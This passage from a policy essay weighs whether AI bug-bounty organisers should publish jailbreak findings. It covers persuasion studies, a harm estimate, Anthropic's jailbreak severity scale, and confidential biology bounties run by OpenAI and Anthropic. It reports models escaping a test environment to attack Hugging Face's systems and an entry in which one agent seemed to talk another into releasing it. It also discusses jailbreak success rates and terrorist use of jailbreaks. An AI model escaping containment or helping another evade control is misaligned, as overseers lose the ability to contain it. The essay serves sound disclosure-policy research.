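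In the first round, in late July, the script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced them with an account of a recent incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, the models escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's real systems. The breach was serious, though its immediate consequences were limited.

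Engagious reported that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future risks as implausible scaremongering. But it gave no figure for the effect, and the incident was not the only change to the script. The second version also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. The study therefore supports the claim that examples persuade better than warnings, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the example. The Hugging Face attack was also a real event that no human had directed, which makes it harder to dismiss than something a bounty participant got a model to do.

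Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, though it had been major news in the technology industry. An entry in a bounty archive is far less likely to reach them unless a journalist or campaigner publicizes it.

Examples may also add little support for regulation, because support is already high. Participants in Engagious's first round backed all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, who preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute conducted the poll on 10 and 11 June, more than a month before the Hugging Face attack became public.

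Examples may do more to make people care about a policy they already favour. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public ranks AI low among important problems. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several prominent warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that the stories caused the rise, though search data can't prove it or show whether anyone's opinion changed.

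The same researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Vivid stories did not always help. One message, in which a speaker recalled an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole mental health theme. Because the test did not show people any documented failures, it offers only indirect support for publishing bounty results.

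Trippenbach and colleagues explain the response to the suicide stories partly by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They accept that a single tragic case can make people overestimate how often such cases occur, but still recommend using these stories to make AI a more important political issue. That may work for a campaign, but a regulator who follows the most memorable cases could neglect harms that are more common but less memorable.

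Examples can also advertise the technology. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a pre-registered experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, found that direct exposure to generative AI made people more positive about it and did not increase their sense of personal risk. Participants also became more supportive of progressive social policy, so people can like a technology and still support government action. The experiment tested exposure to AI in general, not to its failures. But a bounty finding can be both a failure and an impressive performance, such as when a model carries out a difficult cyberattack. Levermore expected contests that look for dangerous capabilities to generate more hype than those that look for harmful behaviour.

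Even when an example convinces people that something must change, they may disagree about what to change. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that many of the same companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Many people concerned about safety saw the attack as a sign that worse would follow once open models, whose safeguards users can sometimes remove, caught up with OpenAI's. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objected that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes, and that the real lesson was not that AI had gone rogue.

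Almost all of this research concerns the general public rather than the policymakers Levermore hoped to convince. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI. That study surveyed 690 local officials, mainly about adopting technologies such as self-driving vehicles. The case that examples persuade legislators therefore still rests largely on episodes like Sydney.

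### Whether a redacted example persuades as well

No published experiment appears to have compared a full example with a redacted one. The available evidence suggests that most non-specialists don't need to see the prompts. Bennet quoted the chatbots' replies and briefly described the situation, but didn't reproduce the users' prompts. Engagious's participants heard a simple retelling of the Hugging Face attack, and many were horrified. An organiser could probably remove the technical details of a jailbreak from an example without much reducing the example's effect on audiences like these.

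The details matter more when someone disputes the example. Anyone who wants to judge Smith's claim that Roose was trying to break the chatbot has to read Roose's side of the conversation. Turtayev and colleagues made their winning entries easier to judge by printing the prompts and marking in red any wording that might have nudged the model. They also disclosed that in one entry, where an agent seemed to talk another into releasing it, the persuasive agent was following a script. A two-sentence summary could easily have led readers to think that two AI systems had conspired. The full version is less dramatic but gives a sceptic more reason to trust it.

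Redaction is harder when the dangerous part is the model's answer. If the organiser removes weapons information from the answer, readers see only a claim that the model provided it, and must trust whoever checked. They have good reason to believe a company that admits a serious failure in its own product, but if the company calls the failure minor, they need an independent opinion from someone who has read the whole submission.

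## What a published attack gives a malicious user

A published jailbreak can cause harm only after someone reads it, tries it, gets a useful answer from the model and acts on that answer. An organiser deciding whether to release a submission has to judge how likely each step is, because one very unlikely step can make publication fairly safe. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about tests of models' hacking skills. It cites capabilities that researchers studied heavily but that never became practical threats, and proposes assessing capability together with operational factors and impact.

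### Five conditions and a simple calculation

For publication to add harm, five things must be true of at least one malicious person:

- They see the publication.
- They would not have found the method, or one as good, without it.
- They use it before the developer blocks it.
- It gives them uplift, meaning harmful ability beyond what they could already get from available tools, including weaker models.
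- They can act on the model's output, which may take money, materials or skills that no chatbot supplies.

Multiplying these together gives a rough estimate:

expected added harm = N × (1 − d) × u × g × a × L

N is the number of malicious readers, and d is the share of them who would have found the method anyway. Of the rest, u is the share who use it in time. Of those users, g is the share who gain uplift, and a is the share of that group who then carry out an attack they could not otherwise have managed. L is the average harm from one such attack.

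These numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 malicious people read a published jailbreak for cyberattacks. If 60% would have found something as good by themselves, 400 remain. Half of those try it before the fix, which leaves 200. One in five of them learns something new from the model, so 40 people gain uplift, and one in twenty of those carries out an extra attack. If each of these two attacks does $100,000 of damage, the expected harm from publishing is $200,000.

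The chance of independent discovery and the time to a fix make a large difference to the result. To vary the second, suppose that half of the readers who will ever try the jailbreak do so in the first 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. Keeping the other invented numbers the same, the expected number of extra attacks is:

| Readers who would have found it anyway | Fix after 7 days | Fix after 30 days | Fix after 90 days | No fix |
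|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 9.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The worst case is about sixty times as bad as the best, although the jailbreak and its readers are the same in both. An embargo is meant to give the developer time to block the method completely before publication, which would make u zero and the other factors irrelevant.

In practice, the two factors depend on each other. The longer a flaw stays open, the more people will find it on their own, so a jailbreak that nobody can fix moves towards the bottom row of the table. Publishing it then mostly makes attacks happen sooner than they otherwise would.

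The formula also leaves out the harm that publication prevents. Publishing an attack can push a company to fix a flaw that criminals are already using, as CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline can. An organiser should subtract the prevented harm from the total, though it is at least as hard to estimate as the harm that publication causes.

### Would attackers find the method anyway?

Two people Levermore consulted in 2023 for the Rethink Priorities report gave different answers to this question. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, worried that bounty participants would share insights and techniques that others could use. He thought the problem deserved more serious study. Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer, argued that if a dangerous misuse is possible, well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find it anyway,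 so a bounty only raises the chance that well-intentioned people find it first.

Rice's company sells bounty programmes, but the argument doesn't depend on that. In the formula's terms, Rice expects d to be high. This is plausible for a government hacking unit or a large criminal group, which can pay people to look for jailbreaks full-time. It's much less plausible for an individual with a grudge and only a chatbot subscription, and publication helps that person most. Rice's argument is also about running a bounty, not publishing its results. Once the developer has the submission, the well-intentioned side has its head start, and posting the prompt publicly doesn't add to it. One can therefore accept Rice's case for bounties and still share Wijk's worry about what participants do with their findings.

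If a finding is dangerous enough and the developer can't fix it quickly, Levermore suggests shutting off access to the model until a fix is ready. That would protect people but would considerably disrupt the model's ordinary users.

More recent tests give some idea of how hard it is to discover an attack independently. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. Rice is clearly right about the first two, since almost anyone who wants a jailbreak can afford to look for one, but a working jailbreak for either of the others would save an attacker a great deal of effort.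 Publication is therefore likely to do the most harm for the models with the best safeguards.

A model that resisted jailbreaks in one test may still fail in another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got cyberattack assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol. But the gap between well-protected and poorly protected models limits how much any one publication helps an attacker. Someone who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can use a model that can be jailbroken for $300, so a published jailbreak of Fable 5 gives them only the difference in capability between the two models.

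Jailbreak attempts can also succeed by luck. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The rates for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, are 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological ones, and the chemical rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 1.4%. If attempts were independent, twenty tries would break Gemini's chemical safeguards about 69% of the time and GPT's about 25% of the time. They aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist the next. The attacks also come from Gray Swan's public competitions, so an amateur would probably do worse. A published method that works saves the amateur the search and the failed attempts, which might draw the developer's attention.

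According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the same tests, from research by one of them, found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. So an attacker today can do without any particular new publication, but only because earlier ones are available. An organiser who judges submissions one at a time could reasonably conclude that each adds little to what is already available, but a hundred such decisions could still make the next jailbreak much easier to find.

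### How quickly developers can block it

Developers can sometimes block a known technique within weeks. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Amazon researchers reportedly found a way past its safeguards soon after. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic trained a better classifier, which stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, and that a US government testing centre confirmed the result. Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, three weeks after the launch.

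The remaining 1% matters more if someone can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. But an account that triggers the classifier a hundred times should be easy to notice, so this kind of block works best when somebody is watching for repeated failures.

Google is less optimistic about repairs. It has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A developer can often block a particular technique, or even a family of them, quite fast. However, Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can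 withstand every adversarial prompt. The relevant period for a decision about publication is therefore the time needed to block the submitted technique and its obvious variations, which the developer is in the best position to estimate.

Some of the delay in fixing software comes from users, who may take months to install a patch. A company that hosts its own model can change the safeguards on its servers for everyone at once, so publication after a fix is safer for a hosted model than for typical software. But the developer of an open-weight model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The last column of the table applies to those copies, although users who can remove a model's safeguards may not need a jailbreak.

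Developers also have to find out that a method is circulating. Anthropic has contracted outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and keeps several rapid responses ready. These firms can see a jailbreak that is posted openly, while one that criminals sell privately may have fewer users but stay in use for longer.

### What the model's answer adds

The Amazon finding also shows why getting past a safeguard isn't enough to cause harm. In Anthropic's tests, many less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could find the same vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit them. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic described the case as borderline and close to routine defensive work. If Anthropic is right, publishing the method would have embarrassed the company but given attackers little, since they could have used a weaker model. Anthropic had an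 obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison with other models.

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that some jailbreaking methods reduced a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Someone who used the method that reduced the score most would get past the safeguards but lose most of the model's useful knowledge. The loss varied a lot between methods, so an organiser can't assume it will make a given jailbreak harmless.

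Reliability matters most when a harmful project has many steps. If a technique gets a correct answer 80% of the time and a project needs ten correct answers, the technique will get all ten on the first try only about 11% of the time. The user can ask again, but has to know which answers were wrong. An expert might know, but a novice, whom a chatbot would otherwise help most, usually won't. A jailbreak that works reliably across a whole field is therefore much more dangerous than several narrow ones. Anthropic tests for something close to this by requiring a universal jailbreak to answer all ten of its queries.

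### Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), intended to let developers and governments discuss the risk of a jailbreak in consistent terms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners who helped to start it. The scale has four axes, which cover several of the conditions above:

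| Axis | What it measures | How scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 for no gain; 4 for expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types it works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher when the model does more of the work |
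| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; full score if it is public |

Anthropic distinguishes between expertise in hacking and skill with language models. Capability gain concerns the first, and depends on whether the output would help an expert or only a beginner. Ease of weaponisation concerns the second. One jailbreak might produce excellent attack code but take an experienced prompter days to reproduce. Another might work for anyone at the first attempt but reveal nothing that a textbook doesn't contain. Publishing a complete prompt removes much of the need for prompting skill, but doesn't help a reader who can't understand the answer.

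The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however famous or easy to use it may be. The calculated level is a minimum. The assessor may raise it but not lower it, for example if:

- a single output is dangerous enough to need a response, such as a new critical hole in widely used software;
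- the developer has no fix in prospect; or
- the jailbreak would be much more dangerous in combination with other known ones.

Adding Anthropic's scores roughly corresponds to the multiplication of risks used earlier, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The main difference is that a zero for any factor makes the product zero, whereas on Anthropic's scale only a zero for capability gain makes the total zero. A confidential jailbreak can therefore still get a high rating from the other three axes. This seems right for a company deciding how urgently to fix a vulnerability, because secrets can leak.

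Consider a hypothetical jailbreak that produces expert-level attack code for many kinds of software from one short prompt. It scores 4 for capability gain. Let B be its score for breadth and W its score for ease of weaponisation, both of which would be high. While a trusted finder keeps it confidential, its total is:

4 + B + W + 0

If someone posts the prompt publicly, the total becomes:

4 + B + W + D

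where D is the maximum score for discoverability. The model and the technique are exactly the same, but the post has added everything that one of the four axes can contribute. Whether this raises the final level depends on how close the first total was to the next threshold. The public version would probably be critical. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that one of Anthropic's own examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, is rated CJS-4.

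An organiser who uses the scale to decide whether to publish a jailbreak should therefore score it as if it were already public. The confidential score is low partly because the jailbreak is still secret, so using it would make publication look safer than it is. The difference between the two scores roughly measures what publication adds. It will be smaller for a technique that standard red-teaming would find, which Mitchell lists between the public and confidential cases, and zero for one already on social media.

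Ratings also change over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it, but one that does so today scores zero for capability gain because every scanner already detects it. The ban on lowering a level doesn't prevent the lower score, since the assessor would be calculating a new score against a new baseline. An organiser that withholds a jailbreak today because of what it reveals could likewise review the decision once ordinary tools can reveal the same thing.

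The scale is an incomplete guide to publication. It covers only cyberattacks, and the time to a fix can only raise the level. It also leaves out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from using the same jailbreak on an agent that controls a company's production systems. An organiser can't predict everywhere people will use a model, but can at least ask whether the most dangerous uses are already common.

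Anthropic's draft rating system may not become the industry standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own. Like Anthropic's, it resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10.

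### Do criminals reuse published attacks?

Some dangerous groups are interested in jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak chatbots so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in offensive operations.

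These accounts support the conditions about motive and action, but not the claim that publication was responsible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't trace either group's methods to a bounty, a research dataset or a post on social media. The groups could have copied published prompts, bought private ones or worked out their own. Still, if Boko Haram has to train its members, they presumably don't all find jailbreaking easy, which suggests that Rice's argument fits them less well than it fits a professional hacking group. The number of readers is also a poor guide to the number of users, because one person who follows the research could teach everyone else.

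The LLMail-Inject replays showed that old attacks can remain usable, and criminals can combine public techniques as researchers do. Jailbreakers who don't want to sign an NDA often post their findings on X, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note, so criminals have a regular supply. Outsiders have a harder time observing how criminals use these findings.

The companies that host the models are in a much better position to find out. After someone publishes a jailbreak, a company could search its logs for the prompt and close variations, compare the number of attempts before and after publication, and check how many led to a harmful answer. It could also check whether the same accounts had already been trying other methods, to estimate directly how many people would have succeeded without the publication. This count would miss open-weight models running on private computers, but it would replace two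 of the invented numbers in the calculation with measurements.

Software security has a longer record of disclosure, but its findings only partly apply to AI models. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or from the patch that fixes the flaw, so it blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically. It also describes a long-held view among security specialists, shared by the US government, that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. But that view concerns software flaws that someone can repair, and defenders benefit because a report tells them what to fix. Most people who read about a jailbreak can't repair the model and have to wait for its developer to do it.

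Resilient Cyber cites research showing that security teams that choose which software vulnerabilities to fix by CVSS severity alone do no better than teams that pick at random. CVSS scores measure how bad an attack could be, but not whether anyone is carrying it out. Security teams now also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which combines more than 1,400 features of a vulnerability with data on real attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit it within 30 days. Organisations that use it can cover the same amount of risk with an eighth of the repair work.

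If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, many alarming ones will attract little criminal interest, and a few modest ones will spread widely because they are convenient. A high CJS rating would then be a good reason for caution about publication but a poor predictor of reuse. Building a similar prediction system for jailbreaks would require records of which published techniques people went on to try, and those records would have to come mainly from AI companies.

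### A bias finding and a CBRN jailbreak

The calculation gives very different answers at the two ends of the range of AI bounties. One bounty finding was that Twitter's cropping program preferred emojis with lighter skin. Many malicious people could have read it, so N might be high, but it gave them almost nothing to use, because the program was already doing any harm a racist could have used it for.

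Secrecy offers little protection against a harm that needs no attacker. While a biased cropping program is in use, it affects people every time someone posts a picture, so keeping the finding confidential only prolongs the harm and stops users from avoiding it. Some findings of bias can be exploited, though. If a bounty showed that a company's hiring software favoured a certain phrase, applicants could use that phrase to their advantage until the company fixed the software. The damage would still be limited, and a short embargo would prevent most of it.

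For a CBRN jailbreak, the last two factors in the product have opposite effects on the expected harm. Very few readers could act on the output, since making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions, but the harm if one of them succeeded could be enormous. If each of the 40 people who gained uplift in the invented example had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm would be $40 million, or 200 times that of the cyber jailbreak. If the chance were one in 10 million, the expected harm would be $400,000.

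Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the calculation can't show whether such a jailbreak is moderately or extremely dangerous to publish. It does show that publishing can be dangerous even when an attack is unlikely to succeed. Levermore recommended caution in disclosing directly harmful capabilities until the developer had trained the model further to prevent them, and gave the much milder example of a phishing scam. The case for waiting is stronger for a weapon, and some details may never be safe to release. An organiser can reduce the danger by removing the prompts and outputs so that readers can't copy the method. But even if the organiser announces only that a jailbreak exists, attackers learn that it's worth looking for one.

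## Closed disclosure: confidential programmes and their terms

If an organiser doesn't want attackers to learn even that a jailbreak exists, everyone who knows about it has to keep quiet. OpenAI and Anthropic try to ensure this in their bounties for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons. They choose who may take part, and participants agree to confidentiality before they start.

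### How organisers keep participants quiet

For its 2025 biology bounties, OpenAI invited people from a vetted list of red-teamers. Others could apply with their affiliation, a brief account of their track record and a 150-word plan. Levermore's report for Rethink Priorities mentions stricter checks for testers who receive non-public information about a model, including whether they have disclosed findings in the past and even government security vetting. Checking past disclosures makes leaks less likely, but it may exclude researchers who have shown their skill by publishing.

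Accepted participants then sign an NDA. A researcher who finds a software vulnerability independently can negotiate the publication date when reporting it, because they have signed nothing and could publish anyway. Participants in a closed bounty give up this bargaining power before they know what they will find or whether the company will accept their findings.

Testing also takes place where the organiser can supervise it. OpenAI moves accepted participants to a dedicated bounty platform, while Anthropic has worked with HackerOne. The company decides whether a jailbreak is valid and how much to pay for a partial success, so participants who want a payment or another invitation have a further reason to follow its rules.

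Legal protection can also depend on joining a confidential programme. Some disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to get harmful output from a model breaks developers' usage policies, and that a safe harbour may not cover it because ordinary security programmes often exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes them from its public Safety Bug Bounty and directs researchers to its private campaigns. Someone who wants OpenAI to approve and pay for a search for biological jailbreaks therefore has to sign the NDA.

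### OpenAI's biology bounties

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI opened a bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. The challenge, set out in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), was to find a single prompt that would make the agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical hazards, starting from a new conversation. The first person to do this would receive $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success.

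OpenAI repeated the challenge for GPT-5 that September with the same rewards. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the prompt now also had to avoid triggering moderation, the automated checks for forbidden content. This made the task harder but closer to what a real attacker would need to do.

The next round, for GPT-5.5, had only five questions, all on biology. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but no longer listed a prize for using several prompts. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

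Before that round ended, OpenAI announced that the bounty would become a continuing private programme. OpenAI doubled the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6, though GPT-5.5 was in scope only until its testing period ended. Researchers can now apply at any time, and those who applied to the GPT-5.5 round don't have to apply again.

| Announced | System | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
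| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | One prompt for ten biology and chemistry questions | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | The same, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt for five biology questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | A universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

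For the rounds with fixed dates, OpenAI described the NDA in the same words each time: "All prompts, completions [model outputs], findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Because the NDA covers communications, participants can't publish OpenAI's rejection of a submission or the reasons for it. In this summary, OpenAI mentions no end date and no exception for jailbreaks it has fixed. For the continuing programme, OpenAI says only that participants will sign an NDA.

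None of the four announcements reports how many people took part, how many jailbreaks they submitted or whether anyone won. Outsiders therefore can't tell from them whether OpenAI doubled the reward because nobody had succeeded or because it wanted to attract better attackers to a more capable model.

OpenAI publishes some results of its other biological testing. In the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI wrote that sustained attacks by experts could make the model fail. A separate classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks, and the final safeguards blocked all the serious ones that testers had found and verified. The card came out on 23 April 2026, five days before testing in the GPT-5.5 bounty began, so it can't include that round's results. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quotes OpenAI's description of the programme as a "public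 bug bounty", open to researchers selected by invitation and application. The public could not see what those researchers found.

A company can publish the number of findings without revealing how they work. OpenAI has disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports between May and August 2025, while OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some of them led to product changes. OpenAI could publish a similar total for its biology bounties without releasing any prompts.

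### Anthropic's private CBRN programme

Anthropic used its private bounty to test safeguards before releasing them. When it launched the programme in August 2024, it offered participants early access to its next safety system. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the programme began by invitation so that the company could refine its processes and give timely feedback, and the company planned to open it more broadly later.

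In May 2025 Anthropic started another invitation-only round and raised the top reward from $15,000 to $25,000. Participants attacked an unreleased version of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that follow a written list of what the model may and may not discuss (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). The round ended on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new private bounty for the same system on Claude Opus 4.

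A company has a good reason for secrecy while it tests an unreleased safeguard, because nobody outside the programme relies on it yet and the company can fix flaws before release. That reason no longer applies after release, but the confidentiality apparently continues. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants need Anthropic's permission to tell outsiders about any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones". Unlike an embargo, which would eventually end, this rule would still require the finder to get permission years later to describe a jailbreak that Anthropic had fixed within a week.

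Anthropic doesn't treat every jailbreak this way. It ran a public challenge in 2025 and has since opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also accepts reports of universal biological jailbreaks that people find already posted on social media and other public forums.

### The ChatGPT Feedback Contest

Results can also stay private without an NDA if the organiser doesn't release them. OpenAI's contest for feedback on ChatGPT ran from 30 November to 31 December 2022, and participants reported harmful or untruthful outputs through a form in the product. Under the rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022), three OpenAI employees judged the entries on three equally weighted criteria: what they revealed about risks in ordinary use, how new they were, and whether they suggested new ways to gather feedback from more people.

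Participants gave OpenAI a permanent right to reproduce and distribute their entries. OpenAI could also post the winners' names and entries on its website, but it did not have to publish anything. The list of winners was available only to people who asked for it by email within 60 days. The rules contained no confidentiality clause, so participants could apparently publish their own entries. Only OpenAI, however, had all 1,500.

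There is no sign that OpenAI has released the entries. They would have been fairly safe to publish, because the contest's first criterion favoured failures that occur in "non-adversarial conditions", when nobody is trying to break the model, so many entries would have contained no attack to copy. OpenAI might have needed to remove personal information, and one researcher thought the entries taught OpenAI nothing valuable, which suggests that they weren't worth much effort. But outside researchers could have used 1,500 examples of early failures even if OpenAI already knew about those kinds of problems.

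OpenAI planned to publish more from its next contest, a 2023 challenge on preventing catastrophic misuse. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, it offered $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten top submissions and promised to publish novel ideas and entries. After the challenge ended, OpenAI linked to an account of the submissions and what it had learned. The subject was much more dangerous than most of what the Feedback Contest covered, so risk alone doesn't explain why OpenAI promised to publish entries only from the later contest.

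### How 264 AI companies handle reports

There are probably more closed programmes than outsiders know about. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI companies and found ten with private bounties whose scope only invited researchers could see. They chose the companies from product lists in nine AI categories compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. For each one, they searched bounty platforms, the company's website, general search engines and security.txt files, which websites use to publish a contact for vulnerability reports.

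Of the 264 companies examined, 168 had reporting policies or contacts. The other 96, or 36%, had none, although about a quarter of these published some information about their security. Only 8% of companies that develop their own models lacked a reporting channel.

The researchers divided the policies into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour, and found 48 companies (18%) whose policies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. They sorted 422 passages from these policies by theme. To check the method, two researchers independently classified 100 passages. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.816, where 1 is perfect.

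The finding that 27% of companies accept jailbreaks is based on only the 11 companies that mentioned them, of which three accepted them and eight excluded them. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. Eight companies, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.

Safe harbour clauses appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others. A researcher who finds an AI flaw at a company with an older policy that doesn't mention AI may therefore have no clear invitation to report it and no promise of legal protection. The easiest choice is to say nothing, which keeps the flaw from the public much as an NDA would, but also keeps it from the company.

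A published reporting address doesn't guarantee a personal reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak to the address that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives for problems with its models. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

Piao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not examine private bounties, and that companies may accept reports of AI flaws under policies that don't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed such flaws although its policy didn't mention AI. The 36% therefore measures how many companies give outsiders no obvious place to report a flaw, not how many ignore reports.

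### Reasons to keep results confidential

One reason to keep CBRN bounty submissions confidential is that they include the model's answers to a set of dangerous questions, which a participant has to obtain to prove that a jailbreak is universal. The developer can block the prompt later, but the answers will still be dangerous, and it may never be safe to publish them.

A blocked prompt can still be useful to attackers, because it may work on another company's model or form part of a new jailbreak. FAR.AI's success in combining public techniques shows that this risk is realistic. The risk is the best defence of Anthropic's reported ban on revealing resolved findings.

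Confidentiality lets a company give its testers better access. Anthropic could hardly have offered an unreleased safeguard to anonymous contestants who were free to write about it. Levermore suggested going further and letting trusted participants see a model's internal activity or retrain it. If this helps them find a serious flaw before release, the company can fix it before any criminal can use it, a better outcome than any form of publication after release can offer.

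OpenAI also has a reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train their safeguards to block those questions and little else, and a participant's failure to get past them would no longer show that the safeguards were sound. A company can also reuse secret questions in later rounds and compare the results.

Secrecy also makes it easier for the company to count how many participants find the same jailbreak independently, because they can't copy from each other. If eight out of twenty find it, criminals probably can too, and the fix is urgent. If only one does, the company may have more time. In an open contest, several people may submit the same attack only because one of them posted it online.

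Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Anthropic's concern that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. This is a good argument for paying researchers but a weaker one for silencing them, since a company can pay for a finding and still let the finder publish it later.

These reasons support keeping dangerous prompts, the model's answers and unreleased systems secret, in some cases permanently. They are much weaker reasons for hiding how many valid jailbreaks a programme received or how long the company took to fix them. Attackers would learn far less from a total published after the fixes than from the announcement of a winner whose jailbreak still worked.

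### The costs of confidentiality

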